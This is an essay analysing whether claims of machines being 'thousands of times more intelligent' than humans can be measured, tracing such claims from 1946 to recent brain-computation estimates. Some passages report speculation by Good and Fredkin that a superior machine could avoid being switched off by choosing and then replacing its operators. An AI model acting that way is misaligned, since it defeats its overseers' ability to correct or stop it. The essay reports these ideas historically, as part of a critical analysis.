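# What "Thousands of Times More Intelligent Than Humans" Means: Measuring Intelligence in Claims of Machine Superiority

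## What the claim says and what it would take to measure it

Since the 1940s, writers on computing have repeated the prediction that computers will become thousands of times more intelligent than humans, though with different numbers. Today the prediction is usually about superintelligence, the current word for an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Others have put this multiplier at ten thousand or a billion.

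Machines can outdo people without doing so by a measurable multiple, so the multiplier is an extra claim that needs its own support. In the sentence "this train is three times as fast as a horse", the quantity is speed, and the ratio is the same in kilometres per hour or miles per hour. Zero means standing still, and the claim can be tested with a stopwatch and a known length of track. Only the horse is vague, and naming a breed would fix that. The sentence about computers doesn't specify a quantity, a unit, a zero point, a test, or which human is being compared.

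### Which human

Of the details the claim leaves out, the easiest to overlook is which human the machine is compared with. I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s of an "ultraintelligent machine", required it to surpass any man, however clever. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, uses a much lower baseline. It defines human level as roughly that of the median person, and superintelligence as anything that far surpasses that level across the board. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, defines it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, said a machine smarter than all 8 billion people put together would certainly count. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*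 reports both the institute's definition and Tegmark's example.

The choice of baseline can matter more to the multiplier than anything about the machine. If intelligence added up across people as pulling power does across horses, a machine a thousand times as intelligent as one average person would match a thousand people. A machine a thousand times as intelligent as humanity would match eight trillion, a difference of a factor of eight billion. But the assumption that intelligence adds up is shaky. A thousand weak chess players working together do not play as well as a grandmaster, so there may be no number of people whose combined intelligence equals that of one clever person.

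Even comparing a machine with "the average person" requires deciding which people to average over. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticizes AI researchers because they tend to compare their systems with whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators and paid crowd workers. Whether a system counts as "human level" then depends on that sample and on the tasks in the test. The paper proposes grading each task by the share of the world's population that would succeed at it. Nobody has tested the world's population, so the paper uses language models to extrapolate from the groups who did take the tests. The result still involves a good deal of guesswork, but the method specifies which humans the machine is compared with, which most people who make the claim never do.

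### Definitions that name a procedure

An operational definition specifies what to measure and how, so that two people who follow it get the same result. For example, "tall" does not specify a measurement, but height can be defined operationally as the distance from the floor to the top of the head, without shoes, in centimetres.

In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman gave the idea its strongest form, arguing that a concept is nothing more than the operations by which people measure it. Length measured with a rod and length measured by timing a light pulse would then be two concepts, and only experiment could show that they agree. Most philosophers now reject this as a theory of meaning. One reason, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, is the philosopher Carl Hempel's objection that it creates a new concept for every instrument, while science looks for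 fewer and simpler ones. A more modest demand survives the criticism, which is that anyone who puts a number on something should be able to say how to get that number.

Bridgman's worry about switching from one measuring procedure to another is also more serious for intelligence than for length. Rods and light pulses agree wherever both work, but intelligence tests that agree fairly well across people can give conflicting results for machines. Some intelligence tests include feats of memory and mental arithmetic. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) dismisses these tasks as tests for computers, since they are trivial for a machine and doing them well is no sign of its intelligence.

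What the procedure should measure depends on how intelligence is defined. The psychologist Robert Sternberg remarked, in a line quoted in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), that there seem to be almost as many definitions of intelligence as experts asked for one. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some 70. Many of them overlap, but even those that sound alike require different measurements.

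The psychologist W. F. Dearborn defined intelligence as the "capacity to learn or to profit by experience". To measure that, one would give a learner a fixed amount of practice and record the improvement. W. V. Bingham, another psychologist, defined it as the ability to solve new problems, which one would measure by counting how many unfamiliar problems a subject solves. Legg and Hutter's own definition, which they later turned into a formula, is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Measuring that requires many different situations and some way of averaging success across them. A fourth approach is to list traits, and Caltech's *Will Machines Become More Intelligent Than Humans?* mentions reasoning, representing knowledge, planning, learning and communicating. That suggests a checklist, and if a person already has every trait on it, a machine can only match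 that person's score.

These procedures can give different answers about who is more intelligent. A language model that has trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes may solve more new problems than a bright twelve-year-old, even though the child has learned far more from each page. The model would then be more intelligent by Bingham's definition, but the child may be by Dearborn's. The AI researcher François Chollet's definition also favors the child, because it treats intelligence as efficiency in acquiring abilities. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) paraphrases this as capability per unit of input, where the input may be data, computation or knowledge that the designers built in.

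### Four kinds of scale

Choosing a procedure for measuring intelligence yields a number, but not necessarily one that can be meaningfully multiplied. The psychologist S. S. Stevens worked out why during an argument about loudness. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation could be measured, and its 19 members were still divided when they reported in 1940. They had used a loudness scale of Stevens's as their test case. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how far the numbers can be altered without losing their meaning.

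His four kinds appear below. The AI examples come from Perrier (2025), *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*. Parameters are the adjustable values inside a model.

| Scale | Everyday example | Example from AI | Harmless changes to the numbers | Strongest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Type of architecture | Any relabelling | Same or different |
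| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Place on a leaderboard | Anything that keeps the order | More or less |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Capability score from a statistical model of test answers | A new unit, a new zero | How much more |
| Ratio | Length | Training time, energy use, number of parameters | A new unit | How many times as much |

Length and temperature show the difference between the last two rows. A 20-metre plank is twice as long as a 10-metre one, and it is still twice as long when both are measured in feet (65.6 and 32.8). The ratio of 20 °C to 10 °C is also 2, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. The ratio changes because the zero on each of these temperature scales is a convention. The Kelvin scale starts from absolute zero, and on it the two temperatures are about 293 and 283, so a day at 20 °C is about 3.5 per cent hotter than a day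 at 10 °C.

On a thermometer whose zero sits at 9.99 °C, a 10 °C day reads 0.01 degrees and a 20 °C day reads 10.01. The warmer day is now about a thousand times as hot by that scale, though the weather is the same. Anyone free to choose the zero can turn any difference into any multiplier above one.

The main trouble with "thousands of times more intelligent" is that a multiplier needs a zero point, and psychologists never needed to find one for intelligence. Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval ones, and he thought it unnecessary to define zero intelligence. He reasoned, sensibly, that people differ from one another by much less than any of them differs from having no intelligence. A psychologist comparing pupils can therefore work entirely with the differences between them, much as a weather forecaster can ignore absolute zero.

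Calling a machine "more intelligent", without saying by how many times, requires only a ranking. Perrier doubts that even a ranking is always possible, since one system may beat another at some tasks and lose at others. Current AI is a fair example. In NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* (October 2026), the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner called its abilities "spiky", in many ways superintelligent in mathematics but still short of common sense in places. To call such a machine more intelligent than a person overall, one has to decide how much each task counts. A machine that beat people at every task would rank higher under any weighting, but that still wouldn't show how many times more intelligent it was.

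Ord thinks few people have noticed this second difficulty. Even if everyone agreed on a ranking of all AI systems from least to most intelligent, they would still have to decide which numbers to assign to them. His example is chess, where Elo ratings are derived from a more basic number, each player's strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Elo is the logarithm of strength, scaled so that a lead of 400 points makes the odds ten to one. A player rated 2800 is therefore a thousand-to-one favourite against a player rated 1600. The first player is a thousand times better if we compare strengths, but 1.75 times better if we compare Elo ratings. Both figures come from the same games, which give no reason to prefer either.

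The world-population scale of Romero and colleagues has the same ambiguity, although they present it as a ratio scale and it has a natural zero, the task at which everybody succeeds. Each step up divides the share of people who succeed by a fixed number. If that number is ten, one person in a hundred manages a task at level 2, and one in ten thousand manages a task at level 4. The second task is twice the first by level, but a hundred times the first by rarity of success. A task that exactly one living person could do would stand just below level 10. Beyond that point there is no human performance to base the numbers on, so the scale cannot support a claim of "thousands of times".

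A ratio scale of intelligence may still be possible. Stevens believed he had one for loudness, built by asking listeners to judge how many times louder one tone was than another, and he called such scales of psychological magnitudes rare but not unknown. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which asks language models to continue sequences, checks whether its own scores might form a ratio scale. The difficulty of each item depends on a reference model, so the check uses a different reference model and compares the results. On a ratio scale, the two sets of scores should differ only in their unit, like temperatures in kelvin and in rankine (which counts Fahrenheit-sized degrees from absolute zero). A close correlation is not enough, since Celsius and Fahrenheit correlate perfectly but have different zero points. The paper treats the check as a side matter, not as one of its research questions.

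Statisticians have disagreed with Stevens from the start. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using his four types as a guide for designing statistical software, and say that doing so ignores both old criticisms and newer methods of data analysis. This dispute is about how to analyse data, and does not change the fact that 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

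### Knowing and working out

Measuring intelligence also requires separating two abilities that the word covers, which are storing information and reasoning. Stored information is what a person or machine can retain and retrieve. A good encyclopedia stores more facts than any reader will ever learn, such as the boiling point of mercury and the date of the Treaty of Utrecht. Reasoning means deriving an answer that is not already stored. A detective reasons when he sees that the glass from a broken window is lying outside on the lawn and concludes that someone broke it from indoors.

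Psychologists similarly distinguish crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge, from fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve new problems. *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* (2023), a survey of research on groups of people and machines, finds the same split in how people conceive of intelligence in general, either as a collection of skills for particular tasks or as a general ability to learn.

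Multiplication makes more sense for knowledge than for reasoning. An empty shelf is a true zero, and a second set of volumes doubles the amount of paper, so an encyclopedia a thousand times the size is easy to picture. A detective a thousand times as good is much harder to picture. A better detective may reach the one correct explanation sooner, or may solve cases that defeat an ordinary detective, but neither amounts to doing a thousand times as much of the same inference. Romero and colleagues made their scales comparable and found that the knowledge of current AI systems stood higher relative to humans than their other abilities did. A multiplier based on knowledge will therefore overstate the machine's ability if the listener takes it to be about reasoning.

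For any proposed measure of intelligence, we can ask what goes in, what number comes out, and whether "N times" has a meaning on its scale. The third question is easy to answer too quickly. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* gives a later version of Stevens's table, from 1959, which lists counts among the ratio scales and raw test scores among the ordinal ones, even though a raw score is usually just a count of right answers. Both classifications are correct, because twenty right answers are twice as many as ten but need not show twice the ability, since some questions are harder than others. Whether "N times" has a meaning therefore depends on what the number is taken to measure, which is worth asking each time.

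## How writers on thinking machines defined superiority, 1946 to 1979

In Britain the public argument about computers and minds began with an after-dinner speech to radio engineers in London at the end of October 1946. Lord Mountbatten, an admiral and radio specialist, told them that man now had an electronic brain at his disposal. His main example was ENIAC, an American machine with 18,000 valves. Over the next three decades other writers predicted that machines would overtake people, and a few of them said by how much, but they rarely meant the same quantity.

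### The "electronic brain"

Mountbatten praised the new machines for their speed, memory and judgement. The Daily Mail's *Electric brain thinks for man* (1946) gives his example of speed, a problem about the path of a projectile that took a mathematician ten days and ENIAC four seconds. That makes ENIAC 216,000 times as fast as a mathematician working around the clock, or 72,000 times as fast as one working eight hours a day. On memory, *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946), in the New Zealand newspaper Press, reports that the reference library of the future would be a machine the size of a large desk, and a man could get what he needed from it by pressing a few keys. As for judgement, engineers were designing machines to exercise "choice and judgment", and one of them could play a rather mediocre game of chess.

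Mountbatten's figures all measured speed or memory. His only example of judgement was a chess player that he himself didn't think much of. But the word "brain" covers speed, memory and judgement, and in the Press report the machines with judgement come straight after the four-second calculation, so a reader could easily apply the enormous factor for speed to judgement as well.

The mathematician Douglas Hartree, who had recently used ENIAC, thought the phrase misleading. In a letter printed in *The Times* on 7 November, he wrote that these machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do" (quoted in Gonçalves, 2024, *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*). He did not dispute the claims about speed, but he denied that the machines could judge. *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Gonçalves's history of the long dispute between Hartree and Alan Turing, describes Hartree as emphasizing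 how fast the machines calculated and looking forward to using them in physics, logistics, energy and warfare.

He made a partial concession in December, when he told BBC listeners that a machine able to test an intermediate result and proceed according to the answer had "a limited amount of judgement". Sir Charles Darwin, the director of the National Physical Laboratory and a grandson of the naturalist, had described the same ability on air a month earlier, when he announced that the laboratory would build a computer. It might take one course if a result was greater than 7 and another if it was not. Darwin said that this machine would correspond to "a rather higher level of the brain" than the American ones. *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016) covers both talks. Building the machine could not settle the argument, because the two men disagreed only about how to describe what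 it would do.

The first multipliers compared British machines with American ones. In May 1947 a government minister, Herbert Morrison, told the House of Commons that the planned British calculator would work at a thousand times the speed of two machines made for Harvard and the US Navy (Hansard 1947). This ratio is meaningful because it compares machines that all do arithmetic and whose speed anyone can time.

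A newspaper story from the autumn of 1947 called EDSAC, a computer then under construction at Cambridge, "25 times smarter" than its smartest American counterpart. The South China Morning Post's *Slice of Life*, a later column that retells the story, gives the figures behind the claim. The Cambridge machine could handle 500 ten-digit numbers, and the American one only 20. The ratio is 25, so "smarter" evidently meant that the machine could hold more numbers.

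The writer Harold Nicolson (1949) claimed in his column *Marginal Comment* that EDSAC gave its answers 15,000 times faster than even the smartest brain. He also gave the machine's rate as 15,000 basic operations a minute, so the multiplier may assume that a person manages one a minute. Nicolson distinguished this speed from intelligence. He called the machine "unable to think" and claimed that its keepers could occupy it for hours by asking it to multiply a ten-digit number by zero.

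Speed alone would not have satisfied some critics. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in June 1949 that he would accept that machine equals brain only when a machine wrote a sonnet or composed a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt. His condition concerns what happens inside the machine, so no test score could satisfy it. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher at Manchester, rejected chess as a test because people can specify its rules completely. Gonçalves argues that these two objections led Turing, who had until then preferred chess, to propose a test of conversation.

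### Turing and "our feeble powers"

In 1950, Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years, a computer with about a billion binary digits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

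Turing's imitation game cannot measure superiority, because the best a machine can do is pass for a human and leave the interrogator guessing. A machine much cleverer than a person would have to hide the fact to win. Turing therefore needed another standard when he later predicted that machines would surpass people. He made that prediction in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester. He said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control. The passage does not specify which powers he meant or how far ahead the machines would get. It appears in Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), which collects early statements about the dangers of intelligent machines.

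In a letter from about the same time, Turing told Beatrice Worsley, a computer pioneer, that the difference between brains and machines was "largely a quantitative matter", and that a machine would probably need immensely more storage than anyone then had. This resembles the newspaper's way of working out "25 times smarter", but Turing added that even with enough capacity people might never find the right programme. He thought of storage as something a thinking machine needs, so doubling it wouldn't necessarily double the machine's intelligence. He also expected the result to be "another species of the thinking genus", which would make it even harder to express its intelligence as a multiple of ours.

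Anyone claiming that machines could surpass people also had to answer Hartree's objection. In 1949 he had strengthened it with Ada Lovelace's remark from the 1840s that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Hartree took this to mean that it could do nothing else, which would imply that a machine may be far faster than its programmer but can never be cleverer.

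*Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) describes how three speakers in one BBC series disagreed about the remark. Hartree repeated it with approval. The mathematician Max Newman, who had taught Turing at Cambridge, had reservations, because even a programme of moderate length can lead to calculations that its author cannot predict. Turing rejected it. He said that we do give the machine its orders, but we need not know their consequences. If a machine did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated it.

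This shows that a machine can surprise its maker, but a roulette wheel can do that too, and nobody considers it intelligent. To show that a machine could be cleverer than its designer, someone had to explain how its results could be better as well as unexpected.

### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist with a mathematical bent, offered an explanation and a unit of measurement. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) declined to ask what intelligence "really" is. He wrote that people have problems and want answers, and that answers are easy to find because any long enough random sequence contains all of them.

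Ashby's example is a short equation of 13 symbols. If each symbol could be any of 50 letters and signs, there are about 2⁷³ possible strings, so about 73 yes-or-no choices are enough to pick out this one. Ashby calculated that if the left and right turns of colliding molecules are read as a code, a cubic centimetre of air spells out the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. The air is useless for doing mathematics because it also spells out all the false equations. A child who learns mathematics stops writing down the false ones, and so produces less but selects better. For his purposes, Ashby defined intelligence as the power to select appropriately.

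He measured selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Suppose he needs a plumber and knows of only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection. That choice leads his secretary to make a much larger selection, of 15.6 bits, by finding Green's number among 50,000 others in the telephone directory (2 to the power of 15.6 is about 50,000).

Ashby answered the argument that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. He supposed that medieval engineers must often have said that no machine could give out more work than a man puts into it. Yet a stoker can keep a whole factory running by shovelling coal, because his small effort releases the much larger energy in the coal. Similarly, a designer can specify what would count as a solution, connect the machine to a source of random variation, and leave it to reject possibilities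 until one passes.

Ashby's own device, the homeostat, did this on a small scale. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle. When somebody disturbed the settings, it tried others from about 300,000 random combinations until all four needles settled at the centre. Ashby had not worked out beforehand which combinations would succeed.

Ashby also wrote in the essay that a workman has a thousand horsepower available from an engine, while his own muscles supply only about a tenth of a horsepower. The engine therefore amplifies his power 10,000 times. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would let a "brain-worker" bring an IQ of a million to his problems, which is the average human score of 100 multiplied by 10,000.

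Among the main texts of the period, this seems to be the earliest number given as a multiple of human intelligence, rather than of speed or memory. Ashby had been thinking about the idea for a few years. The index to his private journal lists a "Million I.Q. engine" on page 4276, which falls between the start of *Volume 16 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* in 1952 and the start of Volume 18 in 1953.

Ashby's claim is more modest than it looks, because the IQ of a million belongs to a person using the amplifier, just as the thousand horsepower belongs to a workman using an engine. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier* explained the idea to the public by comparing the machine to a bulldozer. Ashby borrowed the ratio of 10,000 from engines, without measuring anything, to show what an amplifier of that size would do. Just before, he remarked that IQs above 150 are scarce and that tests find none above 200,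 so his figure is 5,000 times the top of the scale he was using.

Bits look more promising than IQ as a basis for multipliers. They have a true zero, since somebody with only one option selects nothing, so the secretary's selection really is 15.6 times the size of her employer's. But they have the same difficulty that Ord found in chess ratings. Picking one item out of a thousand takes about 10 bits and picking one out of a million takes about 20, so the second selection is twice as large in bits but is made from a thousand times as many alternatives. Bits are the natural choice for an engineer designing a telephone line, because they measure how much the line has to carry, but it is less clear why they should be the natural choice for intelligence.

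They also don't measure how hard the selection is. Deciding between Brown and Green may depend on which of them is honest and which can mend an old boiler, while the secretary only has to know the alphabet. Most people would say the first task needs more intelligence, but it scores 1 bit and the second scores 15.6.

Bits also don't measure how long a selection takes. A machine that tried a million strings a second would need nearly 400 million years to go through every possible version of the 13-symbol equation. If it found the equation at the end of that search, its selection would be the same size as that of a mathematician who went straight to the equation. Ashby knew that blind search soon becomes unmanageable, and he discussed ways of shortening it.

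In a later essay, *What is an Intelligent Machine?*, Ashby described a limit on such selection. People and computers can select better than chance only by using information they have received and processed. A machine that selected 10,000 times as much as a person would therefore need enough information to do so. If nobody has run the experiment that would decide between two theories of a disease, a better selector may be able to identify the experiment needed, but it can pick the right theory only by luck.

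### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, quantified nearly everything about superior machines except their intelligence. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described a series of steps toward such machines. The first step, and the main problem, was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He reasoned that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, so most of the necessary evolution must already have happened by the lizard stage. People could then probably build a machine with the intelligence of a baby at many times the expense. A further small percentage increase in cost would produce the baby Newton "and better".

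They could then educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. After that, Good expected science to develop explosively, meaning far faster than ever before. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

Good measured the gaps between the creatures on his ladder in money, by what it would cost to build a mind like each one. By that measure Newton is slightly above an ordinary baby, and both are far above a lizard, much as Stevens pictured people bunched together a long way from zero intelligence. A historian of physics would put Newton far above nearly everybody. The cost of building a mind and the amount it can discover are both real quantities, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same ratios.

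Good allowed that he might be wrong and that machines might reach a ceiling, becoming "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information, with an immense memory but only a modicum of intelligence. They would still translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling, but his description of it made clear that an enormous memory alone would not make a machine superior in the sense he cared about.

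Three years later, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined that sense, describing an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". To apply this definition, one would list the intellectual activities, find the best person at each, and check that the machine is far ahead of that person. This requires only a ranking within each activity, so there is no need to weigh theorems against poems or to use a multiplier.

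Good's definition is demanding, because a machine that far surpassed everyone at everything except telling jokes would not qualify. Good did not say how large the margin had to be or list the activities. The definition also doesn't rank two machines that both qualify if one is the better mathematician and the other the better diplomat.

Good drew his most famous conclusion from the definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any human and could design even better machines. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He had made much the same argument in 1959. The mathematician John von Neumann had described a similar threshold in 1949,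 in lectures that Muehlhauser quotes. He said that automata below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler automata, while those above it can build others more complex than themselves.

The first step of Good's argument is strong. If people managed to build the machine, a much better designer should be able to improve on it. The later steps also assume that each improvement makes the next one easier to find, or at least not much harder, and this does not follow from Good's definition. If each new design takes ten times as much thought as the one before, and each new machine thinks only twice as well, the explosion dies down. Good did not discuss this possibility, which makes his "unquestionably" too strong.

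The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make people by the usual method. Good agreed that this would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build such a machine could have an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". He gave no calculation for this. Taken literally, his estimate means that an ultraintelligent machine would cost twice as much as one with human intelligence, so the multiplier again applies to money.

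Good estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and that a machine of the 1960s could already store that many without much difficulty. But he did not think that matching people in storage made machines their equals. For him, the "near magic" of human memory was the ability to recall the right item when it was needed.

He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each chess game for a similar reason. A machine might otherwise beat a grandmaster with an opening trap from its memory, which would be "a hollow victory". Shuffling would make memorized openings useless, so the machine would have to work out its moves.

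The largest multiplier in the paper concerns value. Another writer had estimated that the economist J. M. Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good thought it might not be extravagant to value an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, though he added that the sign was uncertain, meaning that the machine might do harm on that scale. Money is measured on a ratio scale, so "a million times as valuable as Keynes" is meaningful even if the estimate is a wild guess. But a machine could be a million times as valuable as Keynes without being a million times as intelligent. A chemist who is only slightly better than her rivals may be the one who finds a drug worth more than everything the others ever did.

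Good's definition stayed in use longer than his figures did. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted the definition in full in *Technological Singularity*, where he argued in 1993 that superhuman intelligence was coming soon.

### From "incalculable" to a million

In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. According to the article, Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research at MIT, predicted that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months later.

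Minsky later insisted that the magazine had misquoted him, so the forecast is poor evidence of what he believed, though it does show what several million readers saw in 1970. It describes three levels of intelligence. The first two are human levels, and the third has no number attached. The latest year in its range was 1978, the year Good had guessed in 1962.

Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of the field drawn largely from interviews, quotes the MIT computer scientist Edward Fredkin as saying that it is very hard to keep a machine a million times smarter than you as your slave. He thought pulling the plug would not help, because such a machine could make sure that nobody ever pulled it. Ashby had also used the figure of a million, but he applied it to a machine with a human at the controls, while Fredkin applied it to the machine alone.

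Fredkin did not say what his figure of a million measured, and his argument doesn't need it. Good had made the same point without a figure in 1970, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces. Good suggested that, to stay switched on, a machine could recommend who should be appointed as its operators, choose older men who were not worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. The machine would only have to be better than its owners at the contest over whether it stays on, so it doesn't matter whether it is ten times or a million times as intelligent in general.

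The British psychologist Christopher Evans made one of the period's few attempts to define intelligence for both people and machines. In *The Mighty Micro* (1979), a popular book about the coming effects of the microchip, he defined it as the ability to adjust appropriately to a changing world, and held that the more versatile a system's adjustments are, the more intelligent it is. He divided this ability into factors, including storage capacity, processing speed and software flexibility. Engineers can measure storage and speed, and a machine may well have a thousand times as much of either as a person, but they have no comparable unit for flexibility. Calculating an overall multiplier would require inventing such a unit and deciding how much flexibility is equivalent to a doubling of speed.

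### The story around the number

Claims of this kind usually come as part of a story in which machines reach human level and quickly pass it, we become to them what animals are to us, and they succeed us, all by a certain date. The parts of this story originated at different times.

The idea that machines will succeed humans is the oldest of these. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler wrote that people were creating their own successors and would in the course of ages find themselves "the inferior race". Turing referred to Butler's work when he wrote about the future of machines in 1950 and 1951. Many writers did not use the idea. Hartree saw the computer as a tool for calculation, and Ashby wanted a device that would help people with economic and social problems they could not solve themselves.

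Turing's lecture, Good's papers and *Life* all describe machines moving quickly past human level, but only Good gave much of a reason for it. The idea of a single level that machines reach and pass is also doubtful, because a machine passes people at different activities in different years, perhaps decades apart. ENIAC was tens of thousands of times faster than a mathematician at calculating trajectories in the same year that Mountbatten could promise only mediocre chess. Good's definition avoids this problem by requiring a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity.

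Animals stand for early machines in one comparison and for humans in another. Good's lizard is an early stage, a mind simple enough to build first. He also noted that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human being and joked that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. The *Life* article compared humans to animals instead, attributing to Minsky the remark that, if we were lucky, the machines might keep us as pets. That comparison is about power, and a man's power over his dog comes from buying the food and holding the lead, which doesn't show how many times more intelligent he is. No ratio can be calculated from algebra, where the dog scores zero, and the dog is better than the man at following a scent.

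These writers were more precise about when machines would arrive than about how intelligent they would be. Turing predicted that a machine could pass as human in conversation by the end of the century. Good first guessed 1978 and by 1965 said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century. All these dates passed without the predicted machines, which counts against the forecasters' timing but doesn't show that such machines are impossible.

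The *Life* article predicted when machines would escape human control, but it didn't say how many times more intelligent than people they would be. Ashby gave a multiplier in 1956, but for an amplifier that people would still control, and he said only that work on building it could start immediately. In 1979, Fredkin applied the multiplier to a machine that its owners could no longer control.

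## Measuring intelligence by computing speed

Some later futurists based multipliers like Fredkin's million on computing speed. They divided the number of operations a computer performs each second by the number the human brain performs, and treated the result as a multiplier of intelligence. By this measure, a computer that performs a thousand times as many operations per second as a brain would be a thousand times as intelligent.

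Dividing a machine's speed by the brain's is valid because operations per second have a true zero. But nobody can directly measure the brain's operations per second, and inferring intelligence from speed requires a separate argument.

### Good's millionfold advantage

In 1965 Good expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, which he estimated was about a million times the brain's rate. Because the brain does so many things at once, he didn't conclude that such a computer would be a million times as intelligent.

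Good estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons. If each fired a thousand times a second, near the maximum rate for a neuron, the cortex would produce five trillion pulses a second. A computer that handled a billion pulses a second, one after another, would be 5,000 times slower than the cortex, even though each of its parts was a million times faster than a neuron. Good therefore thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts working at once. He suggested connecting artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters.

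Good also saw a weakness in this argument. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain may do a lot of duplicate work to compensate. A machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations. He could not say how many fewer, but later writers tried to estimate the number.

### Estimating the brain's speed

In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the computing speed needed to match the human brain. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers could already program a computer to do its job. The retina processes about ten images a second, detecting edges or movement at each of a million points. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina,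 so Moravec calculated that matching it would take 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

Scaling up by size assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. Moravec had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. Merkle also used neurons in *Brain limits*, but he allowed for between ten billion and a trillion in the brain, so his estimate ranges from 10¹² to 10¹⁴.

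Moravec's figure allows only about a thousand instructions per second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate one. He was thinking instead of efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together.

In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second at each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He later settled on 10¹⁶ in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and the book's appendix, *SingularityisNear Appendix* (2005), uses the same figure. Like Moravec, he was estimating the computation needed to reproduce the work of the brain's regions. He estimated that simulating every neuron in detail would take about a thousand times more. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he lowered the estimate to 10¹⁴.

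The most careful survey of such estimates comes from a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared four methods:

- adding up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms
- scaling up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, as Moravec did
- calculating the most computation that the brain's energy supply could pay for under the laws of physics
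- using the rate at which information moves around the brain

He measured computation in floating-point operations, single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. He found estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. He gave the retina method less weight, partly because the rest of the brain may differ from the retina. He warned that the science is "very far from settled".

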